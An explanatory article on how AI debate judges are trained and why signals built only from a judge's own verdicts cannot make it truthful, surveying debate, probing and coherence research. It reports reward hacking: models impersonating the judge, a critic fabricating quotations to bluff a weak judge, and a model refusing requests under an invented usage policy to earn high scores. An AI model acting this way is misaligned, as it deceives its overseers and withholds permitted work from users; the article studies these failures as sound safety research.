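# Training an AI judge on debate results, on agreement with itself or on its own later verdicts

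## Judges, debaters and where a judge's training labels come from

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue over a question, a judge picks the winner, and training strengthens whatever helped each copy win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method with a human judge. Later experiments often used a language model as the judge. Its verdict on a debate, or on a single answer, becomes the reward, which is the number that training tries to increase in other models. Training can pass the judge's errors on to those models, so the judge's users need to know how it learned to judge, and especially where the verdicts in its own training data came from.

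### The debate game

In the version Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge reads the transcript and decides who won. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a person who stopped reading there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. As long as both debaters are strong enough to find the line of argument that decides the matter, they can follow that one line instead of listing every consideration about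 every destination.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. In their analogy from complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks can directly verify only answers that come with a short proof (the class NP). If the same judge rules on debates between perfect players, it can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The proof assumes a fixed judge that checks the final statement without error. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, observe that earlier work mostly analysed the game between the debaters for a known judge and neglected debate's role as a training protocol.

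### Frozen and co-trained judges

Debate training needs more verdicts than people can supply. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, collected debates between humans with human judges, which took 19 people from February to August 2023. A model can judge far more debates. Irving and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested training a model to predict the human verdict. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so they expected this model to need less ability than the debaters, and therefore less data. They also pointed out that anyone can measure how well it imitates a person by showing both the same debate. Still, a model may not benefit from debate as a human judge does, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests.

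The simplest arrangement is a frozen judge, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the debaters train. The debaters can then learn to exploit a judge that never adapts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains a model on a model judge's verdicts, and reward hacking is learning to exploit errors in those verdicts. They trained only the answering model, used a weaker, frozen model as the judge, and used the true answers only for evaluation. When the answering model argued alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting commentary in which it impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of cases.

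An opposing critic slowed this down, keeping the judge's verdicts in line with the true answers for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers. The critic also needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, it won on almost all problems by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques.

An obvious remedy is to co-train the judge, updating its weights while the debaters train. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a model learned to write grant abstracts against a judge that trained alongside it. New features of the model's writing fooled the judge briefly, then lost their effect as the judge adapted, which is the pattern developers hope for. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains the judge together with the model it scores, and credits the judge's continued training with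 sustaining improvement, on the ground that a model can improve only as far as its evaluator can recognize the improvement. Kenton and colleagues mention updating the reward model during training as an alternative to their own approach, though they think debate is more likely to keep working as models grow more capable.

Irving and colleagues avoided training the judge and debaters together in their one experiment. Their judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. They trained it in advance on labelled digits, and it reached 59.4% accuracy when the pixels were random. They then kept the judge fixed while two debaters, one honest and one lying, chose which pixels to reveal, and accuracy rose to 88.9%. They wrote that joint training would have been a particularly bad test because it assumes the truth is known at the time of the game.

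That objection applies to much more than handwritten digits. A co-trained judge needs verdicts on the new debates to learn from. If people could supply correct verdicts for all of them, the debates would hardly be necessary. Otherwise, the developer has to label a sample or find another training signal.

### One judge traced to its labels

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describe their judge in enough detail to trace its labels to their source. They trained the judge and the debaters at separate times.

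The judge began as GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. Unmodified, it gave overconfident probabilities. In consultancies, where a single advocate argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, it agreed with the advocate 72% of the time, although the advocate was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on transcripts of 851 debates and 760 consultancies. Each transcript came with a human judge's verdict on which side was correct and a confidence between 50% and 100%.

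Those verdicts came from two earlier projects, the one by Michael and colleagues and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). In Michael and colleagues' debates, the debaters could read the short story that the question was about, but the judge saw only the short quotations they chose to reveal. The judge's score was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round, so judges scored best on average by reporting the probabilities they believed. The judge learned the correct answer after every debate.

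The verdicts depend on an answer key that traces back to people who had read the story. The questions come from the hard subset of QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. A question entered that subset if every annotator with unlimited time to read the story answered it correctly and most of those with only 45 seconds did not.

Such a verdict is an outside label, meaning a statement of the correct verdict that does not depend on the judge in training. It can still be wrong. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the verdicts are possibly wrong, or about 160 of the 1,611 transcripts. The share is probably higher for the transcripts from Michael and colleagues, whose human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The consultancies from Khan and colleagues have another problem. The fine-tuning data kept only the first round of speeches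 but used the verdict that the human gave after the third, so the label rests on arguments missing from the transcript. Lechner and colleagues prove that a small number of judging errors can lead to a large error in what a model learns. However, these mistakes were made by humans before fine-tuning began, and the judge could not add to them by changing its own verdicts.

After fine-tuning the judge, Arnesen and colleagues froze it and trained debaters, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to win its verdicts. They never trained the judge on the transcripts those debaters produced. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but it sided with the early consultants only 36% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this may be partly because the judge's training transcripts came from humans and GPT-4-Turbo, whose speeches differ from a small model's. Retraining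 the judge on the new transcripts would be the natural response, but those transcripts had no human verdicts.

### Following a label back to its source

Anyone checking a judge should first trace every training label back through whatever produced it, as the last few paragraphs did for one set, until they reach either the judge itself or something independent of it. For judges that imitate people, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) usefully separates checking the human verdicts against reality from checking the model's imitation against the human verdicts, and a judge can pass either check while failing the other.

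Some trails lead back to the judge. A self-referential signal is a training signal for the judge that someone could compute from nothing except the verdicts of the judge, its copies or its later versions. It takes three forms, shown here above an outside label for contrast:

```
who won:        target = judge.verdict(debate)
agreement:      reward = 1 if judge.verdict(debate) == majority(copies, debate) else 0
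later verdict:  target = later_judge.verdict(longer_debate)
outside label:  target = answer_key[question]
```

The judge decides who wins a debate, so a judge that trains on the winners of its own debates is training on its own verdicts. In some games, by contrast, the winner doesn't depend on a judge. Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go, where the rules determine the winner whatever the players believe, so a model that learns to predict winners is learning a fact about the game.

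*Agreement* rewards the judge when its verdict matches the most common verdict among copies of itself reading the same debate. *Later verdict* trains the judge to predict the verdict it will give after more rounds, or the one a later version of it will give after more training. Neither method uses the correct answer.

Published systems seldom fit one line of the listing. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), from Meta, trains a judge for models that handle images and text. For closed-ended questions, its labels come from a majority vote over the model's own answers. For open-ended ones, the developers deliberately insert errors, so the labels are based on known edits rather than the judge's opinion. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains one model to both solve problems and verify solutions, and takes the verifier's labels from majority votes among the model's own solutions. In *Multi-Agent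 Evolve* (2025), the judge scores answers against a strict rubric without any ground truth. A critical part of the judge's own training is a reward for output in a format that software can parse, which it could earn in full even if all its scores were wrong.

A label can also come from another model. *ImageRSI* (2026) updates its judge of generated images between rounds, using annotations that a model wrote, and does not treat the judge's acceptance of an image as ground truth. That is sensible, but the labels then depend on the annotating model and what it learned from. The judge's starting model matters for the same reason. *J-Zero* describes its judge as improving without external data or human feedback, but the judge starts from an off-the-shelf reward model, so its verdicts still depend on whatever labels shaped that model.

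### Why developers want to do without labels

The most obvious reason to train a judge without human labels is cost. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that human labels are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so as training proceeds the labels describe the output of an earlier version of the model. A signal computed from the judge's own verdicts is always up to date and requires only computing time.

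A shortage of reliable labels is harder to fix with money. Elasky and colleagues describe human supervision as limited, and sometimes less capable than the systems it covers. Buhl and colleagues consider models whose work people may be unable to assess efficiently, even with a written justification. Kenton and colleagues note of their own mathematics problems that where true answers exist, a developer would train on them directly and not use a judge. Developers are therefore most tempted to train a judge on its own verdicts for the tasks where those verdicts are hardest to check.

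### The central claim

A self-referential signal cannot, on its own, make a judge truthful. Some verdict rules that follow the truth and some that ignore it earn identical scores under such a signal, so training has no basis for favouring the truthful ones. The judge and debaters may instead settle on a convention, a verdict rule that holds only because they have adapted to it and that another rule could replace with no loss of score. If a judge trained this way does track the truth, it is because an anchor ties its verdicts to the truth. The anchor may be outside labels somewhere in the chain that produced its training labels, or knowledge already in the starting model. Such knowledge may also explain why question-answering models have improved by training on their own majority votes. A developer who wants a truthful judge must therefore supply an anchor and keep checking that it still ties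 verdicts to the truth as the debaters change.

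## Verdict rules that a self-referential score cannot tell apart

Reversing all of a judge's verdicts doesn't change its self-referential score, because that score depends only on whether the verdicts agree with each other. A judge that is usually right therefore gets the same score as one that always gives the opposite verdict and is usually wrong.

### The reversal argument

A self-referential signal scores a judge on whether its verdict on a debate matches another verdict from the same judge, a copy of it or a later version. If a judge is right 90% of the time, a second judge that reads every debate in the same way but names the other side as the winner would be right only 10% of the time, yet it would get the same score on every debate. The second judge's copies and later versions would follow the same rule, so all their verdicts would be reversed too. Any two verdicts that matched would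 still match, and any two that differed would still differ.

Debaters adapt to the judge, so the argument also has to cover what they would do under a reversed judge. In the vacation debate, Alice argued for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Suppose Alaska is the better choice. The reversed judge rules for Alaska only when the case for Bali looks stronger, so Alice tries to win by making the best case she can for Bali, and Bob by making the best case for Alaska. The judge reads the same arguments as before, with the speakers exchanged. The original judge would have ruled for Alaska on those arguments, so the reversed judge rules for Bali, and Bob wins as often as Alice used to.

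Once the debaters exchange strategies, neither can do better under the reversed judge by changing strategy. Let u(x, y) be the probability that the original judge rules for Alaska when Alice uses strategy x and Bob uses strategy y. Alice tries to raise u and Bob tries to lower it. The reversed judge rules for Alaska with probability 1 − u, so Alice now tries to lower u and Bob tries to raise it. If the judge ignores who is speaking, then u(x, y) = u(y, x), so each debater faces the choice that the other faced before. If neither could gain by changing strategy then, neither can gain by changing from the exchanged strategies now.

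The truthful judge and its mirror image therefore get the same score. Training that only maximises this score cannot favour the truthful one, so the outcome depends on where training starts and how the search goes. Many other judges also tie with them, because on a fixed set of transcripts, a judge and its copies could reverse their verdicts on any subset of the debates without losing any matches. With 20 debates, 2²⁰ patterns of verdicts, about a million, all get the same score.

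The argument assumes that only verdicts affect the score, that the model can learn the reversed rule, that the debaters are equally skilled, and that they are free to argue against their assigned side. The last assumption often fails. Suppose Alice must defend Alaska and Bob must defend Bali. Under the original judge, both try to argue well, and Alice has the advantage if true claims are easier to defend. Under the reversed judge, both try to argue badly, which is easy for both. The verdicts then carry little information, copies of the judge may disagree more often, and the score may favour the original judge. Even so, the score can't rule out a judge that always rules for the last speaker, because that judge agrees with its copies however well or badly anyone argues.

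The starting model can also determine which of the two judges training produces. Pretraining already gives a model some information about what it means to win a debate, so the model probably starts much closer to the truthful judge than to its mirror image, and training may never move it from one to the other. In that case, the truthful result comes from pretraining and not from the score, because both judges would score equally well.

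### Three judges for comparison

For example, suppose that a coin toss decides which side is correct in each debate, independently of who speaks last, and that three judges rule on the same debates.

| Judge | Verdict rule | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound-argument judge | Rules for the side with the sounder argument, but misreads one debate in ten | 90% |
| Reversed judge | Reads debates like the sound-argument judge and gives the opposite verdict | 10% |
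| Last-speaker judge | Always rules for the side that spoke last | 50% |

The judge has a 10% chance of misreading each debate, independent of what happened in other debates and of how a copy of the judge read the same one.

The reversed judge has the worst accuracy but is easy to repair. It gets about 900 of 1,000 debates wrong, so anyone who knew it was reversed could flip every verdict and recover the 90% accuracy. A few outside labels would usually reveal the reversal. Flipping the last-speaker judge only produces a first-speaker judge, which is also right half the time, because speaking order is unrelated to which side is correct. The last-speaker judge would also train debaters poorly, since a good argument gains them nothing if speaking order decides the result.

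Actual judges rarely follow a single rule. The frozen judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments favoured long critiques but still responded to the content of the arguments. A trained judge could well follow the sounder argument in most debates and some irrelevant feature in the rest.

### A theorem about consistency

The nearest published theorem concerns a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and not a judge of debates. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model knows even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They feed both to the language model and record its activations. From these they subtract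 the average for all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements, so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, and training adjusts it to minimise this loss, averaged over the questions:

```
consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²
confidence  = min(p(yes), p(no))²
loss        = consistency + confidence
```

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, which the confidence term is there to prevent. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Swapping the two probabilities changes the probe's answer to say that cats are probably not mammals, but the total is still 0.05.

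Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their loss does not determine which side means "Yes". In their evaluation they tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, which requires test labels. Scored this way, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for simply asking the model and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. They add that conjunctions could in principle identify the "Yes" side without labels. A reversed rule accepts exactly the false statements, so it accepts "P and Q" whenever it accepts either half, while a correct rule accepts "P and Q" only when it accepts both. This test would detect a reversed rule, but it would not rule out every other consistent set of answers.

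Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any feature h that is 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe gives the "Yes" statement the probability h and the "No" statement the probability 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h must be 0. A probe that answers truthfully cannot have a lower loss than this one.

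Their second theorem also covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to give any pattern of answers without changing its loss. On each question where its answer differs from the pattern, both of its probabilities p are replaced with 1 − p. Doing this on every question reverses all its answers, as with the truthful judge and its mirror image. The proof needs a slightly corrected loss, because the original confidence term accounts for probabilities near 0 but not near 1.

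The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that training will find one or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which feature the method would find, training 50 probes from different random starting points in each experiment.

In the first experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews and used the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The unsupervised methods distinguished positive from negative reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were added. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods that ignore consistency, also sorted the reviews mainly by the added word.

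A more realistic version added the opinion of a character named Alice, who called each review positive or negative at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the label at the end of the prompt repeated Alice's word, but that would still not be the sentiment. In a subtler test on sorting texts by topic, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and so gives wrong answers whenever the text is about a company. Almost half the contrast-consistent probes reproduced her wrong answers on company texts while doing well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly stayed accurate on company texts.

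T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by these distractions, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes tracked it. Even without a planted distraction, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, changed noticeably between three reasonable prompt wordings. Probes trained on labels worked well throughout, so the activations did contain the right answers. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the failures to the method's assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

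Philosophers have long raised the same objection to coherence theories of justification, which hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. Many incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent, and Moritz Schlick complained in the 1930s that a consistent fairy tale would then have as good a claim to truth as a history book. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), replied that a system must also treat some spontaneous beliefs, such as observations, as reliable, and must stay coherent as new ones arrive. Critics objected that this reintroduces the foundation coherentism was meant to do without, and BonJour later abandoned the theory. Erik Olsson argued in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement between independent witnesses supports what they report only if each witness has some credibility alone.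 In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) connect the training of language models to the related idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises principles and particular judgments until they fit together. They mention the worry that justification is circular when beliefs all support one another.

### When coherent labels match human ones

If coherence cannot identify the truth, the results of Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, need explaining. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, labels a dataset using only a pretrained model and a few logical rules. It searches for the labels with the highest score:

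```
score = α × sum of log P(label | example, all other labels)
        − number of contradictions between labels
```

The first part of the score, weighted by the constant α, is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The second penalises contradictions, such as calling response A better than B and B better than A. The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, usually eight. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradiction. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on.

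Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels to classify answers as right or wrong, or to pick the better of two texts. These models do part of a judge's work, but no debaters trained against them. The table gives their accuracy on held-out examples. The reference labels come from the benchmarks, except for Alpaca, where each label is one crowd worker's judgment.

| Task | Coherence labels | Reference labels | Contrast-consistent search |
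|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Blog posts: which author is a man? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

Human annotators were only about 60% accurate on the blog posts, so the labels elicited an ability that the annotators could not have taught. Wen and colleagues stated that they wanted to measure this ability, not improve it.

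Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a judge. A version of the algorithm labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and they fine-tuned a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet on the labels to make a reward model. They then trained an assistant on its scores. On average, the assistant did about as well as one whose reward model was trained on professional human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison measures how highly that model rated their responses. When the two judges were tested directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. The coherence-trained judge was also trained before the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the two were trained together.

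### Why the mirror image did not win

A completely reversed set of labels would have satisfied some of the logical rules in these experiments. For example, a model that always prefers the worse of two responses never contradicts itself. The mathematics task is different because solutions to the same problem can give several different answers, and at most one of those answers is correct. Reversing the labels there would mark several conflicting answers as correct, which the rules forbid.

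For pairwise comparisons, the rules allow both a labelling and its mirror image, in which every verdict is reversed, so the pretrained model has to separate the two. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. The rules would allow a labelling in which both claims are false. But the model has learned what "harmless" means, so it gives the true labelling a higher probability and therefore a higher score. When Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA from labels that were all wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately. A score that was equal for a labelling and its mirror image would not have guided the search back towards the true labels.

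Qiu and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If the starting model gives a set of answers and its mirror image the same probability, the two are equally coherent. They treat debate as an exact instance of coherence optimisation. For learning from a few labels and many unlabelled questions, they prove that the starting probabilities closest to the process that generates the correct answers give the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy within the family of methods they consider. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to those probabilities, and conclude that it already contains the supervision that seems to be missing. But the guarantee depends on how good the approximation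 is, and a judge working on questions beyond its knowledge has no assurance that it is good.

Wen and colleagues tested a preference that the pretrained model had no way to know about. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. Its accuracy was no better than guessing. They also found that without the logical rules, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but carries no information about the responses.

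### Replications and stress tests

Later work shows that much of the improvement came from the pretrained model. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put examples with random labels into the prompt, which closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped the model recognise the task. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples and enforcing logical consistency closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The search for mutually predictable labels may therefore matter less than Wen and colleagues thought, although reusing predictions can indirectly increase mutual predictability.

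Shrivastava and colleagues also found outside labels in the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same predicted label exactly when they had the same true label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host the national government, and the dataset's answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all marked false. Under the rule, a model that recognises one of these as wrong must reject them all, including any it would have accepted separately. The 90.9% in the table therefore depended partly on the true labels. A check for hidden outside labels needs to cover a judge's consistency rules as well as its training labels.

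In their attempt to reproduce the original algorithm, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required outside labels to locate it. With correct labels, training on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000 raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points. The simpler unsupervised methods improved by less, in most cases not at all, or collapsed to 50–55%.

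In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a LessWrong thread about Wen and colleagues' paper, a commenter who was replicating the method attributed much of its success to consistency and to naming a concept such as truthfulness in the prompt. The commenter also tried the method on a set of everyday moral dilemmas. According to the model's explanation, it separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty. That division is coherent, but it does not establish which choices are right. This is an informal report of one run, and the model's explanation may not match what it did.

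*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a follow-up, compared training on coherent labels with training on less coherent labels of nearly the same accuracy (within half a percentage point), using tasks about people's opinions and preferences. The coherent labels gave better results on all four datasets, by about eight points on two of them. A pretrained model seems to learn a rule more easily from examples that follow it consistently. If that rule is wrong, the model may learn the mistake more readily than it would from scattered errors. The comparison did not test this, since both sets of labels were about equally accurate.

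In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature is more salient than the truth. They used probes and prompted classifiers, including the method of reusing predictions, but not the original coherence search. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the loss depends on how strongly the model represents the distracting feature.

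On a set of public statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, nearly every method followed political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes. The methods' confidence was also about as high on political value judgments, which had no correct answer, as on mathematics. A judge with the same fault would give firm verdicts on debates that its knowledge could not settle.

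Outside labels helped in one of their tests, even though they were about a different subject. The task was to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were all or almost all safe. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

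Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these can go unnoticed where there are no labels to reveal them. Debate training adds a difficulty that none of these experiments included. The researchers inserted distracting features at random, so the features favoured neither right nor wrong answers. Debaters have no reason to use such features at random. If a judge responds to something more salient than sound argument, training will push both debaters to supply it, and the one defending the false answer has more to gain from doing so.

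## Training the judge on who wins its debates

A developer who needs labels for a judge can record who won each debate and train the judge to predict the winner, but the judge itself picked that winner. It reads the debate about Alaska and Bali, rules for Bali, and then trains on a record that Bali won. If the ruling was wrong, so is the label, and training on it makes the judge more likely to repeat the mistake.

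### Why the method works in board games

The idea is attractive because board-game programs learn in much the same way. AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, contains a network that estimates who will win from a given position. The network learns from games the program plays against itself, with each final result as a label. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where one copy of AlphaZero proposes a move, another replies with a countermove, and they continue until the game ends, when even a novice can see which side has the higher score.

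If the network overrates White's position, White will lose more of those games than the network predicted, and training on the results will lower the estimate. But a debate judge that overrates the case for Bali will also award Bali the win, so the result will match its prediction. Running more debates therefore produces more labels without providing an independent check on the judge.

### Who decided the recorded winner

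"Trained on debate results" can describe very different methods, depending on how the winners are chosen. If the current judge chooses them, it learns from its own verdicts. It learns from outside labels if the winner is always the debater whose answer matches an answer key, whatever the judge thought.

Kenton and colleagues tried something close to the answer-key version in a side experiment. They used the true answers to train their critic model to classify fixed solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for persuading their frozen judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly.

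A developer can also take the labels from an earlier, frozen judge. The new judge's errors can't affect those labels, but it learns the earlier judge's errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in a setting without debates in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score responses to a wide range of instructions. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores, and then trained answering models to score well with those judges.

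Judges that gave a score without reasoning first led to ordinary reward hacking, in which the training judge's scores rose while those of gpt-oss-120b fell. Judges that also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning produced answering models that gpt-oss-120b scored very highly. But one of these, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, earned high scores from both judges by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. It did this even though Liu and colleagues had added a rule to the judging prompt against outputs designed to win high scores. The same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

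Some developers may want to replace the frozen judge with the newest one from time to time. The labels then once again come from the judge being trained, but with a delay.

### Which judge predicts itself best

The sound-argument, reversed and last-speaker judges from the previous section show what this signal rewards. Suppose each judge states the probability that it will rule for each side before ruling. Its log loss, in nats, is the average over debates of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that won. The loss is close to 0 for a confident prediction that comes true and 0.693 for a 50–50 prediction.

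The sound-argument judge misreads one debate in ten and can't predict which, so it does best by giving the sounder side a probability of 0.9. Its loss is then −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325. The reversed judge has the same loss because its verdicts are equally hard to predict. The last-speaker judge can predict every verdict, so its loss is 0.

| Judge | Log loss on its own rulings | Log loss of the same probabilities on the correct side |
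|---|---|---|
| Sound-argument judge | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| Reversed judge | 0.325 | 2.303 |
| Last-speaker judge | 0 | infinite |

Scoring the judges against an answer key changes their ranking. The sound-argument judge gives the correct side a probability of 0.9 in every debate, so its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The reversed judge gives that side only 0.1, for a loss of 2.303. The last-speaker judge, which ranks first without the answer key, has an infinite loss because it gives the wrong side a probability of 1 in half the debates. If it gave each side 0.5 instead, its loss would still be 0.693.

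The training method determines how strongly this ranking affects the judge. A developer who keeps the version of the judge with the lowest loss will choose the last-speaker judge. Reinforcement learning that rewards the judge for making rulings it can predict will also select it. Ordinary supervised training has a weaker effect because it treats each ruling as a fixed label. If the judge gives one side a probability of 0.9, nine labels in ten push that probability up a little and one pushes it down by nine times as much, so the average push is zero.

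Small random changes to the judge's probability still accumulate. In the simplest model, each label moves that probability, p, a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 or 0. The average of p stays the same, but p itself keeps moving until it settles near 0 or 1. If it starts at 0.9, it settles near 1 in 90% of cases and near 0 in the other 10%. The judge therefore becomes nearly certain, and its log loss on these labels falls from 0.325 towards 0, but its average accuracy stays at 90%.

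Recording the side the judge is more likely to pick as the winner, instead of a single sampled ruling, would remove the random misreadings. This would raise the sound-argument judge to 100% but lower the reversed judge from 10% to 0%. It would not help a judge that prefers the wrong side every time it reads a debate.

### How the debaters adapt

If a judge always rules for the last speaker, debaters have no reason to argue well, because their arguments don't affect the reward. They would compete to speak last if the rules allowed it. Cues that the debaters control are more dangerous. Suppose length is unrelated to which side is correct, but a judge rules for the longer speech whenever one is clearly longer, and otherwise follows the sounder argument with the usual one-in-ten error.

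At first, one speech is clearly longer in 20% of debates. The judge is right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of them, and its log loss on its own rulings is 0.8 × 0.325 = 0.26. The debaters then learn that longer speeches win, and the share of debates decided by length rises to 80%. Accuracy falls to 58%, and the log loss falls to 0.065. The judge's weights haven't changed, but a developer watching only the loss would see a fourfold improvement. If the judge now trains on these debates, length will have determined 80% of its labels.

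If debaters always wrote up to the word limit, length would become useless again and they would have to find another cue. The next section covers whether this contest settles down or keeps cycling.

Kenton and colleagues saw early signs of this in a judge they did not train. In the runs without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the answering model improved its tactics. In another experiment, they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff. It fabricated quotations, falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem, and added bold type for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. The researchers think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. If the judge had been training on its own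 rulings, each ruling won by a bluff would have become a training label.

### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

A defender could reply that the debaters supply the missing information. Irving and colleagues hope that when both debaters play as well as they can, both will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because a lie gives the opponent something to refute. The honest side would then win most debates, so the winners would be good labels.

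This reply assumes that the judge can correctly check the last step in dispute. Irving and colleagues show how small that step can be, using the example of counting the primes up to some limit. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime.

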